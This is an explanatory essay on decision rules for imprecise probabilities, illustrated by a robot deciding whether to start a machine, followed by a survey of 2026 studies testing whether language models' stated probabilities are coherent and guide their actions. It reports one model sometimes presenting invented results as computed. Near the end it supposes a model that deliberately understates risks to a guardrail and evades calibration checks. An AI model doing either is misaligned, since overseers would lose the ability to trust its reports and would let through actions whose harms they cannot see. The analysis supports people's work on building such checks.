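| Two | 0.23% to 1.1% | Start | Start |

The rules give different answers only in the middle row. Before any reading, waiting is better under every distribution in the set, and after two readings, starting is better under every distribution.

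When E-admissibility and maximality permit both actions, the robot isn't indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would start if someone raised the reward for a successful start from 1 to 1.01. For this robot, the worst case would still be −0.04, so both actions would remain permissible.

With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality always permit the same choices. Troffaes uses the example of a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70% to show that they can differ when there are more options.

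| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Worst-case choice? | E-admissible? | Maximal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | No | No | No |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | No | No | No |

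Option 5 is never the best, because option 3 beats it if the probability of heads is above 35%, and option 2 beats it if that probability is below about 41%. But neither beats it across the whole range, so maximality permits it. The worst-case rule requires it, because its guaranteed expectation of 2.35 is the highest.

Troffaes thinks this may count against option 5. An agent that chose option 2 a fifth of the time and option 3 otherwise would average 2.40 whether the coin landed heads or tails. No such mixture can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution. If the agent can randomise freely, E-admissibility and maximality again permit the same options.

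The worst-case rule explains a common pattern of choice. In an experiment Daniel Ellsberg devised, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue can explain both preferences, since the first requires blue to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. Both preferences follow from the worst-case rule, because a bet on red has a one-in-three chance of winning, while a bet on blue may have no chance. A bet on "not red" has a two-in-three chance, while a bet on "not blue" may have only a one-in-three chance. Another explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged the urn.

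E-admissibility and maximality may be too lenient for someone who wants the robot to act only when its information supports the action. After one "clear" reading, they permit the robot to start even though starting is worse than waiting under part of the range. The owner could instead require starting to be better than waiting under every distribution. Because waiting is always worth 0 here, this requirement gives the same answers as the worst-case rule. The requirement also makes waiting the default, which needs a separate justification.

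The worst-case rule can also depend on the exact upper end of the range, which nobody can justify. After one "clear" reading, starting is the better choice for every prior below 19.2%. If the robot's range had ended at 19% instead of 20%, all three rules would have required it to start. The guardrails that used a cautious set of theories were similarly sensitive to their cutoff.

### When evidence widens the range

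More evidence usually narrows a range of probabilities, but it can also widen one, which is called dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you have no idea whether a claim is true. Someone who knows writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other word on the tails side. They paint over the markings that distinguish heads from tails and toss the coin, which lands with "true" facing up.

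Before the toss, you were exactly 50% confident of heads. Now the coin shows heads only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads should equal your credence in the claim. If your credence in the claim ranged from 10% to 80%, your credence in heads now does too. If "false" had come up, your credence in heads would have ranged from 20% to 90%. You could therefore predict before the toss that your precise 50% would become a wide range.

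White finds this absurd, because the word facing up seems to give you no evidence about how the coin landed. Defenders reply that it does give each committee member evidence, except for one who is exactly 50% confident in the claim. The members just disagree about which result it supports.

Dilation can change what the robot should do. Suppose it knows that 10% of machines are blocked, and that a jam costs 8 times what a successful start gains. Its limit is then 11.1%, so it should start, with an expected gain of 0.1. The machine also has a light that never fails, but the installer may have reversed the wires. With correct wiring, a lit lamp means "blocked", and with reversed wiring it means "clear". Let w be the probability of correct wiring, which for this robot ranges from 10% to 90%. If the lamp is lit,

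P(blocked | lit) = 0.1w / (0.1w + 0.9(1 − w))

which ranges from 1.2% to 50%. If the lamp is dark, the range is exactly the same. Starting now has an expected utility of anywhere from −3.5 to 0.89, so under the worst-case rule the robot waits, whatever the lamp shows.

A robot that foresaw this would pay up to 0.1 to keep the lamp covered. Elga (2012) accepts in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the worst-case rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with Good's theorem that free information is worth having before a decision.

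The robot's plan also conflicts with its later choice. If it picks a policy in advance by the worst-case rule, it will plan to start whatever the lamp shows, because this plan is worth 0.1 under every distribution and the alternatives guarantee less. Once it sees the lamp, the same rule requires it to wait. For an agent with precise credences, this kind of conflict arose only in unusual cases, such as the absent-minded driver or Omega's coin, but here a lamp with doubtful wiring is enough to cause it. E-admissibility and maximality allow the robot to keep to its plan or to abandon it for no reason.

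### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for acting on imprecise credences is acceptable, so a perfectly rational agent must have precise ones. On his view, two rational agents with the same evidence could still have different credences, as long as each agent's credences are precise.

In Elga's main example, someone offers an agent two bets on whether it will rain, one immediately after the other. The agent cares only about money and knows about both offers in advance.

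| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Refusing both bets would be foolish, because accepting both guarantees $5. An agent with a precise credence always accepts at least one, because it accepts Bet A if its credence in rain is below 60% and Bet B if its credence is above 40%.

Suppose instead that the agent's credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility and maximality permit the agent to refuse each bet when it is offered, so the agent may end up with nothing.

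A stricter rule would prevent this by having the agent treat its range as if it were the midpoint, 45%. The agent would then pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. But Elga asks why evidence too vague to justify a credence of 45% should justify a price of $45. He credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with finding a worse problem, which is that the midpoint rule can lead an agent to make bets that no agent with precise credences would make. Suppose exactly one of three machines is blocked, and the probability for each ranges from 10% to 80%. For each machine, the agent is offered a ticket worth $100 if that machine is blocked. If it values the tickets one at a time, it will pay $45 for each, spending $135 in total, and is certain to get back only $100.

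Alternatively, the agent's beliefs could change when it acts. If refusing Bet A narrowed its range of probabilities for rain to between 60% and 80%, it would then accept Bet B. But it would have become more confident of rain just because it refused a bet, which gives it no evidence about the weather.

The agent might instead keep its beliefs unchanged and plan to accept Bet B if it refuses Bet A. Elga objects that if the agent cares only about money, it has the same beliefs and faces the same payoffs from Bet B whether it has just refused Bet A or was never offered it. Refusing Bet B should therefore not be irrational in the first case and rational in the second. Elga makes the same objection to a rule under which each refusal is rational but the sequence is irrational.

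Some philosophers answer that a rational agent sticks to its plans because agents that do so fare better. An engineer would probably find this persuasive and program the robot to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A, which avoids the loss. But Elga is asking whether the robot would be making a mistake if it refused Bet B when offered it, and programming the robot to accept doesn't answer that. Updateless theorists and their critics disagreed about the same question.

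### Replies to Elga

The worst-case rule survives Elga's argument if the agent looks ahead. If the agent accepts Bet A, it will also accept Bet B, since that turns a possible loss into a certain $5. If it refuses Bet A, it will also refuse Bet B and get nothing. It foresees both outcomes, so it accepts Bet A. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against Elga's objection in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga concedes the point. But the same rule leads the robot to pay to keep the lamp covered.

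Moss replies differently, comparing the two bets to a moral dilemma. Someone torn between caring for a sick parent and taking a job abroad might turn down the job because they have sided with their parent, then change their mind and turn down a chance to arrange care at home. They may end up with neither the job nor the care, and regret it, without having been irrational either time. If they had refused both while siding with their parent throughout, we would think they had made a mistake. Similarly, an agent with imprecise credences can act on one distribution in its set and later change its mind about which one to act on, even though its evidence hasn't changed. That would explain why refusing both bets seems irrational in some cases and excusable in others.

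For a programmed agent, the comparison raises the practical question of how often it may draw a new distribution from its set. A robot that draws one for every decision will sometimes refuse both bets. If it draws one in the morning and keeps it all day, it will never refuse both, but for that day it will act exactly like an agent with precise credences.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) think Elga's standard is too demanding. They argue that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that a rule may legitimately permit an agent to refuse both bets without requiring it to do so. They also point out that Elga's argument would apply to people who can't compare two valuable things, such as a career in music and one in law. These people can also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, but it would be strange to conclude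 that all valuable things must be comparable.

This reply works better for a theory of belief than for a robot's owner. The owner can agree that the robot's credences reflect its evidence and still object to a rule that lets it turn down a free $5.

### Should an agent go with its best guess?

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni, a writer on decision-making under deep uncertainty, argues against the objection that an agent with imprecise credences may as well settle on one number, since it has to act anyway. The main example is whether to campaign for a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might hold back careful developers while reckless ones carry on. Someone who has thought hard about both possibilities may be unable to say either that one is more likely or that they are equally likely. If forced to guess, they might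 say that a pause would help, but DiGiovanni holds that an answer given under pressure needn't be what the person believes.

The agent could give each distribution in its set a weight and take the average. With equal weights on priors of 5% and 20%, the robot would start from 12.5%, move to 2.9% after a "clear" reading, and start the machine. DiGiovanni objects that the weights are often as hard to justify as the original number, and that there may be more than one way to make them equal. An example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrates the second problem. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. The probability that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2 if we spread our credence evenly over the possible lengths, 1/4 if we spread it over the possible areas of a face, and 1/8 if we spread it over the possible volumes.

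The limits of a range can be just as arbitrary. DiGiovanni accepts this, and thinks real beliefs are too vague for any exact set to represent, but still considers a set less arbitrary than a single number. This is a reasonable defence of the set as a description of belief. It is less reassuring under the worst-case rule, because an arbitrary choice between 19% and 20% decided whether the robot could start.

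Critics also point to skilled forecasters, whose precise estimates about world politics do much better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that an imprecise forecast isn't a random guess, so beating chance doesn't show that precision is better. Success at predicting elections also may not carry over to questions about the distant future, where nobody has been able to check the forecasters' predictions. In the robot's case, people can open the machine and see whether it was blocked. Where such checks are possible, they should eventually narrow the robot's range of probabilities.

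DiGiovanni favours maximality, which often permits many options. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that it may not even settle whether an impartial donor should fund malaria nets or grant wishes for sick children, because saving lives affects population, technology and the environment in ways that are very hard to weigh. Some see this as a reason to reject imprecise credences. DiGiovanni replies that the problem comes from trying to count every consequence into the indefinite future. Maximality gives sensible results for ordinary goals, since no plausible distribution makes wandering blindly into a road safer than staying on the pavement.

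When several options remain, DiGiovanni thinks the agent can choose between them for reasons other than their total consequences, such as a duty not to harm people. A robot whose probability range extends above and below the 4.8% limit could therefore leave the machine off because an operator might get hurt. The duty would then justify the choice, which neither the evidence nor the decision rule could do.

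### An agent that never learns

If the robot leaves the machine off whenever its evidence is inconclusive, it may never get better evidence. *The Learning Trap* (Pandori 2026) tests this with simulated agents. The essay responds to DiGiovanni's view that we can't tell which actions do the most good in the long run. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and designed the simulations, and Pandori reproduced the results.

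In the main simulation, an agent chooses 500 times among ten projects and a safe option worth 0. Each project has an unknown average value, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, so about half do harm. The agent sees a noisy result each time it tries a project. Pandori compared a Bayesian agent that used Thompson sampling and had precise credences with two agents whose estimates for every project initially ranged from −1.5 to 1.5. One of these, the defaulter, tried a project only if its lowest estimate was above 0. The other, the free-picker, chose at random among the options that maximality permitted, including the safe one.

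| Agent | Average total value over 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | About 661 |
| Free-picker | About 670 |
| Defaulter | 0 |

The defaulter never acted in 300 runs. Seven trials of a project with an average result of 1 would have raised even its lowest estimate above 0, but the defaulter would never make the first. The free-picker began with 11 permissible options, had fewer than two on average after 100 steps, and ended with one. An agent that knew every project's value from the start would have earned about 770, so the free-picker lost little by starting with such wide estimates.

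The defaulter and the free-picker had the same imprecise credences, so the simulation shows that the defaulter's losses came from how it responded to them. It doesn't show that picking freely is safe, because a bad project in the simulation causes only a small loss each time and the agent can drop it. If one of the ten projects could destroy the agent or kill someone, trying them at random would be too dangerous. That is why the cautious agents discussed earlier relied on a mentor to show them what was harmless.

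Pandori's second simulation removes feedback. The agent chooses once between two actions, its evidence is perfectly balanced, and it never sees the outcome. Acting on a precise best guess does no better than tossing a coin: both average about 0.001 in value over 200,000 trials. This follows from the set-up, in which the guess has no connection to the truth. The result supports DiGiovanni's view for decisions of this kind, but it doesn't show how many real decisions are like this.

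The last model asks whether it is worth exploring an unfamiliar area once. Staying at home earns 1 per step. The unfamiliar area earns 2 per step if it is favourable, and otherwise costs 50 on the first visit, after which the agent goes home. If the agent has T steps and p is the probability that the area is favourable, exploring is better when

p > 51 / (T + 51)

With 10 steps, exploring is better only if p is above 84%, but with 500 steps p need only be above 9%. An agent whose credence ranges from 15% to 90% should therefore explore if it has 500 steps, and it need not settle on one value for p, because exploring is better under every distribution in its set.

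DiGiovanni raised three objections in reply. The first is that the argument for imprecise credences never favoured inaction, since it gives no more reason to do nothing than to do anything else. The second is that exploring may reveal some new considerations without revealing all those that determine whether an action does more good than harm. The third is that the agent may not know how many steps it has. If T could be anything from 100 to 500 and p might be as low as 15%, exploring loses 28 on average in the worst case, so the comparison is unsettled again.

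These objections are weaker in the robot's case. Its owner may know roughly how many machines it will start and what a jam costs, and the robot finds out quickly whether a start succeeded. It can also take another reading instead of risking a jam. A second "clear" reading would bring its whole range below the limit, so all three rules would let it start.

### When an agent's own predictors disagree

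An agent may also contain several predictors that disagree. Tanwisuth (2025), in *Well-Founded Arbitration Under Internal Epistemic Pluralities*, an unpublished draft, proposes two conditions that such an agent should meet before acting. Each predictor scores every available action from 0 to 1. The agent summarises the scores, for example by averaging them, and turns the summary into a policy with the exponential formula. It may act only if

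- any two sets of scores with the same summary would lead to nearly the same policy, so that the summary leaves out nothing relevant to the choice; and
- every acceptable way of weighting the predictors leads to nearly the same policy.

"Nearly the same" means that the relative entropy between the policies is below a fixed limit. If either condition fails, the agent abstains.

The draft's worked example contains a mistake. One predictor scores three actions 1, 0 and 0, and another scores them 1, 0.1 and 0. Trusting only the first predictor instead of only the second should change the policy by about 0.001 nats, not the 0.041 that Tanwisuth reports. Since the draft's limit is 0.01, the agent would pass the weighting test it is supposed to fail.

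Tanwisuth's conditions test whether the predictors' disagreements affect the choice, not how much harm the chosen action could do. Predictors trained on the same faulty records may all give a dangerous action the highest score, and the agent will then meet both conditions and take it.

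## Do language models act on their own beliefs?

The simplest way to get a probability for a guardrail is to ask the agent how likely its proposed action is to cause harm. A language model's answer is useful only if the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, change correctly in response to new evidence, and have some connection to what the model does next.

A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, it could give perfectly consistent probabilities and then choose its actions at random. Several groups of researchers tested the conditions separately in 2026. They use "belief" to mean a probability that an experimenter can measure, which leaves open whether a language model believes anything the way a person does.

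### Three ways to measure a belief

It is easy to ask any language model what it believes. But the answer is also generated text, and the process that produces it may not be the one that produces the model's action. The model could also misreport its belief.

Researchers can instead examine a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They collect activations from many cases in which they know the truth, then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that recovers the truth from the activations. A probe can find information that the model doesn't report, but it can also find information that the model never uses. Suppose a robot's memory contains a photograph of the jam, in a file that its control program never opens. A probe could read the photograph, even though the photograph has no effect on what the robot does.

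The last method infers an agent's beliefs from its choices, but those choices also depend on its utilities. If the robot leaves a machine off, it doesn't necessarily think a blockage is fairly likely. It would leave the machine off if it had a credence of 6% in a blockage and treated a jam as 20 times as bad as a successful start is good. It would do the same with a credence of 3% if it treated a jam as 50 times as bad. To separate beliefs from utilities, researchers have to tell the agent what the payoffs are or estimate its utilities too.

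### Are the probabilities coherent?

Suppose a model has to judge whether a textile plant will close. One of its sources is a newspaper that may be careful or careless. The probability of closure should be an average of the probabilities in those two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

This rule is called the law of total probability. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models follow it, using the same 1,590 prompts for each. Training for the Scientist AI Predictor would penalise breaking the rule, and Potash wanted to know how well models follow it without such training. Each prompt was a separate conversation, so a model estimating the chance of closure couldn't see what it had said about the newspaper.

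Potash measured the gap, in log-odds, between a model's direct answer and the answer that its other probabilities imply. If a model gave the four numbers above but put the chance of closure at 40%, the gap would be 0.41.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists when the wording changes | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
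| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points. For some questions, Potash tried three wordings to see which gaps persisted. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. More of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings. DeepSeek was almost exact on most questions and far off on a few, and the measure of persistent gaps gives those few more weight. The figures for persistent gaps are rough because they come from only 83 comparisons per model.

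Models did best when the prompt stated every probability. They did worst on claims with several linked parts when the prompt used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. Haiku's average gap in those cases was 0.80. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and when one wording of a question led a model to reason longer, its answers were no more consistent.

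DeepSeek and GLM each made one mistake that resembles the self-delusion of an agent that treats its own action as evidence. The prompt described batteries whose charging speed technicians had chosen. The question was how likely a randomly picked battery would be to succeed if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek answered 67%, the success rate among batteries that the technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The right answer was 60.5%, which follows from DeepSeek's own answers to the component questions.

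Even a modest gap between the risk a model states and the risk its other answers imply can change a guardrail's decision. If a model puts the risk at 4% and its other answers differ from this by 0.37 in log-odds, they could imply a risk of 5.7%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would permit the action at 4% but block it at 5.7%.

A large gap can also be a warning that an answer is inaccurate. Within each model, answers with gaps above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as answers with gaps below 0.1. This is partly because two very different estimates of the same quantity can't both be close to the truth. A small gap is much less informative, since a model that answered 50% to every question would have no gap.

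Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of real events, using 30 sets of related questions. For example, a model might give a film a higher chance of scoring at least 95% with reviewers than of scoring at least 90%. When the models answered related questions in separate conversations, their forecasts broke the rule being tested in more than half of the tests for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered them in one conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

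Differences between the tests probably explain much of the contrast with Potash's best results. Filbry and colleagues used older models and asked about future events without supplying the relevant information. They also counted violations, whereas Potash measured their size, and even a tiny inconsistency is enough for a Dutch book. The improvement within a conversation doesn't show that a model's probabilities are better supported, because a model that has already answered 60% can calculate 40% for the opposite outcome from that answer.

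### Do models update as Bayes' theorem requires?

Filbry and colleagues tested updating with two games. In a version of Twenty Questions, a model tries to identify an animal and estimates how likely each answer would be for each candidate. Bayes' theorem then determines what the model's credences should be, so the game tests only whether those credences are consistent with the model's own estimates. In the other game, ProteinWorld, the model can use up to six experiments to work out which of eight invented proteins it is studying. The prompt supplies the prior and the probabilities of the results, so there is a single correct posterior.

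When the five models had to answer without reasoning first, their credences all moved far from the correct ones after a few observations. This also made them worse at choosing what to ask or test next. By the end, a Bayesian agent playing the same games gave the true answer, on average, over 30 percentage points more credence than any model did.

Reasoning made a large difference to the three models that could use it. In the simpler version of ProteinWorld, their posteriors were close to exact regardless of how many experiments they had run, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian agent. In Twenty Questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

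A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior, so solving it requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported invented results as if it had. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent. An invented result can look the same as a calculated one, so anyone using such a model in a guardrail should check that the code ran.

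Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that models get worse at updating their beliefs over the course of a game. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, using both probes and direct questions. In one game, each model had to work out which of two types of opponent it was facing. If one type plays action A 80% of the time and the other 40%, the odds that the opponent is the first type should double each time it plays A, whether in round 2 or round 20.

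Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' updates with the correct ones using a correlation introduced in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). For beliefs read from activations, this correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. In two more complex games, it fell that far by the third turn. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small.

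This seems to conflict with the near-perfect updating that Filbry and colleagues found, but their models could reason before answering and had all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues' probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their result is closer to the one that Filbry and colleagues got without reasoning.

Training can also improve updating. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recommends flights. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred.

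Tsvilodub and colleagues compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B. The first had no training for this task, and the second had learned from the flights that users preferred. The third had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong because the assistant also had to infer the users' preferences. The third version agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, the second 69%, and the first about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When the third version disagreed with the assistant, it tended to favour the assistant's second choice.

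The third version had an advantage on this measure because it had trained on the assistant's recommendations. But the Bayesian examples could plausibly be better training data anyway. The user's choice depends on preferences that the model can't see, just as the technicians' choices depended on what they saw inside the machines. The Bayesian assistant recommends what the available evidence supports, so a model that copies it learns to respond to that evidence.

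### Do actions follow from beliefs?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence about a patient and asked how likely the patient was to have a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave the same model the same evidence and had it diagnose the patient or decline to. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks of 200 cases each.

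They checked two things that should hold for almost any agent that acts on its reported belief, without assuming that they knew the models' utilities. One is that the report should include everything the agent's choice reveals about the patient. Suppose a model reports a 30% risk for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 50, the model's choices contain information that its reports leave out.

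All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, most by a small amount. Using the model's action as well as its report to predict the patient's condition reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models.

The other check is whether choices move in a consistent direction as the reported risk rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task. Six more were compatible with this, and the remaining one, Llama on the fever task, failed. Models that did well on both checks didn't necessarily have coherent probabilities, so testing for coherence can't replace testing how a model acts.

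Passing both checks wouldn't show that a report is honest. Suppose a model always reports half the risk it acts on. Its reports would still rise with the risk, and its choices would give no information beyond what is in the reports. The model would pass both checks, but a guardrail with a 5% limit would let through risks of up to 10%.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred beliefs from many answers at once. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 questions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number per case that could explain all the answers, and tested it by predicting answers they had held back.

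For the most capable models, the number correctly predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer about 80% to 95% of the time. Simply asking for a probability was nearly as informative, and for the best models it gave over 90% of the full method's predictive power. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in different ways. A model should act at any probability above 20% if someone sets that threshold directly, if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or if it stands to win four points or lose one. The strongest models treated these descriptions as nearly equivalent. Weaker ones often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. That might be reasonable risk aversion, but it means an observer can't assume that a model acts at the threshold its instructions imply.

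Small models have trouble acting on their own beliefs even in simple cases. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six of them, the largest with 12 billion parameters. In one case, a student has failed every course. Unnecessary support would cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout would cost 1,000, so the model should intervene if the chance of a dropout is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Some models changed their probabilities when they saw the costs, although the costs are not evidence about the student. They also chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had given.

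Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues then trained each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the actions that followed from them. This made the models substantially more consistent, even on subjects and wordings left out of the training. The training didn't teach them whether their probabilities were right, so a model could learn to act consistently on a bad estimate.

Another test replaced one of the costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the intervention takes. The threshold can't be calculated without that cost, so the model should give its probability, say what is missing and decline to act. Models learned to do this but then made worse decisions when all the costs were given. Five of the six models did best when one copy checked for missing costs and another made the decision.

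### Information that models have but don't use

Sobotka and colleagues found that models' activations often contain better information than the models report. Probes of these activations estimated four of five hidden facts, including an opponent's strategy and an opponent's card in poker, better than the models' own answers did. Yet the models used this information badly. In about 95% of simple two-action games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play.

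That 95% is how often a model could have done better, even by a tiny amount. The size of the problem is clearer from Llama's play, which covered only 34% of the distance between choosing at random and playing optimally. Part of the shortfall came from a bias toward the letter A. Models often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was called A, but a much lower one when it was called B.

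A probe may find information that a model has no way of using, so these results don't prove that the models were acting against their beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the information was available when the model chose, in a form that its later steps could easily read. They also found the same pattern when they used the models' reported beliefs instead of probes. When they altered the activations to suggest a different opponent strategy, the models' play moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

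In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss 20B navigate a small grid, where it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model "thought" it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They measured the gap as the value the model lost by not making the best move according to these two estimates. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

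After reasoning, the probe identified the exact position in only 13% of cases it hadn't trained on, down from 35% before, so the model's improvement didn't come from a clearer picture of the grid. The estimated values were also poor. They predicted 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the method's accuracy changed.

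Some of the study's evidence is more direct. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning to see which move it favoured, and found that its preference usually settled about halfway through. They then tested the effect of adding one sentence that recommended the model's second choice. This always changed the preferred move when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and changed it 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. Editing the model's activations to favour a particular move worked in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random edit.

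Editing activations worked better in the flight study. Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted a pattern representing a belief about the user, such as that the user cares a lot about price. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The version of the model trained on Bayesian recommendations was right 77% of the time, while the version trained on users' choices was right 52% of the time, close to chance.

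These two studies may have got different results partly because their edits differed in size. In the flight study, editing one position in one layer also had no effect, and Tsvilodub and colleagues had to alter about 32 positions across eight layers to get one. The model that responded had also been trained on the task. A failed edit doesn't show that a model ignores its beliefs, because the edit may have changed too little of what the model uses.

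### How much do the studies disagree?

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models act on something like a belief, while Sobotka and colleagues describe a gap between models' beliefs and their actions. Differences between the models tested explain some of this disagreement. Smolin and Wilder got their best results from models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, and the older and smaller models they tested did much worse. Sobotka and colleagues mainly tested models that are weaker than today's best. When they tried GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

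The studies also differ in what they measured. Smolin and Wilder would call a model coherent if its actions can be predicted from its beliefs, while Sobotka and colleagues would measure how much it loses. A model that always waits for a probability twice as high as it should before acting would be coherent in this sense but would still lose money.

The medical study by Yamin and colleagues is easier to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's. A statistical test can detect a small amount of missing information even when the reported probability predicts most of what a model does. Both studies found that the strongest models' reported probabilities are useful but incomplete.

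### Testing a stated probability before an action

A guardrail can get the probability of harm from the model and apply the limit in ordinary code. The model then doesn't need to act on its own beliefs, and a bias toward the letter A can't affect the decision. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried something similar when they read each model's belief with a probe and used a formula to find the flight with the highest expected utility. This raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant from 69% to 78% for the model trained on users' choices, and from 84% to 86% for the other model.

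The guardrail works better if the model's risk estimate includes all the information the model has about the risk. The medical study suggests that some of this information appears only in the model's choices. If a model estimates the risk at 1% but would decline the task if given the choice, that choice may also be evidence of risk, and a cautious guardrail could block the action because of it.

Deciding when to ask for a probability is harder. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. A probability from a fresh conversation may therefore differ from the one the acting model would give. But if the guardrail asks the acting model after it has settled on a move, the model may give a number that fits its choice. The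 guardrail could ask in both conversations and investigate if the answers are far apart. It could also break the question into parts, as Potash did, though with three possible causes of harm this takes seven questions instead of one.

None of these checks would catch a model that consistently halves the risks it reports. To catch one, developers have to compare its stated probabilities with how often harm occurs. If harm follows 10% of the actions that a model rated at 5%, they can lower the limit. This works for dented machines and failed deliveries, where developers have many outcomes to count, but a model that misreports on purpose could be accurate about these and lie about a rarer, more serious harm.

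The experiments also provide little evidence about very small risks. Potash used only questions whose correct answers were between 10% and 90%. The lowest threshold for action was 5% in Smolin and Wilder's study and 9.1% in the study of small models. A guardrail against deaths might need a limit of one in 1,000. An error of two percentage points hardly matters when the risk is 40%, but it is 20 times that limit.
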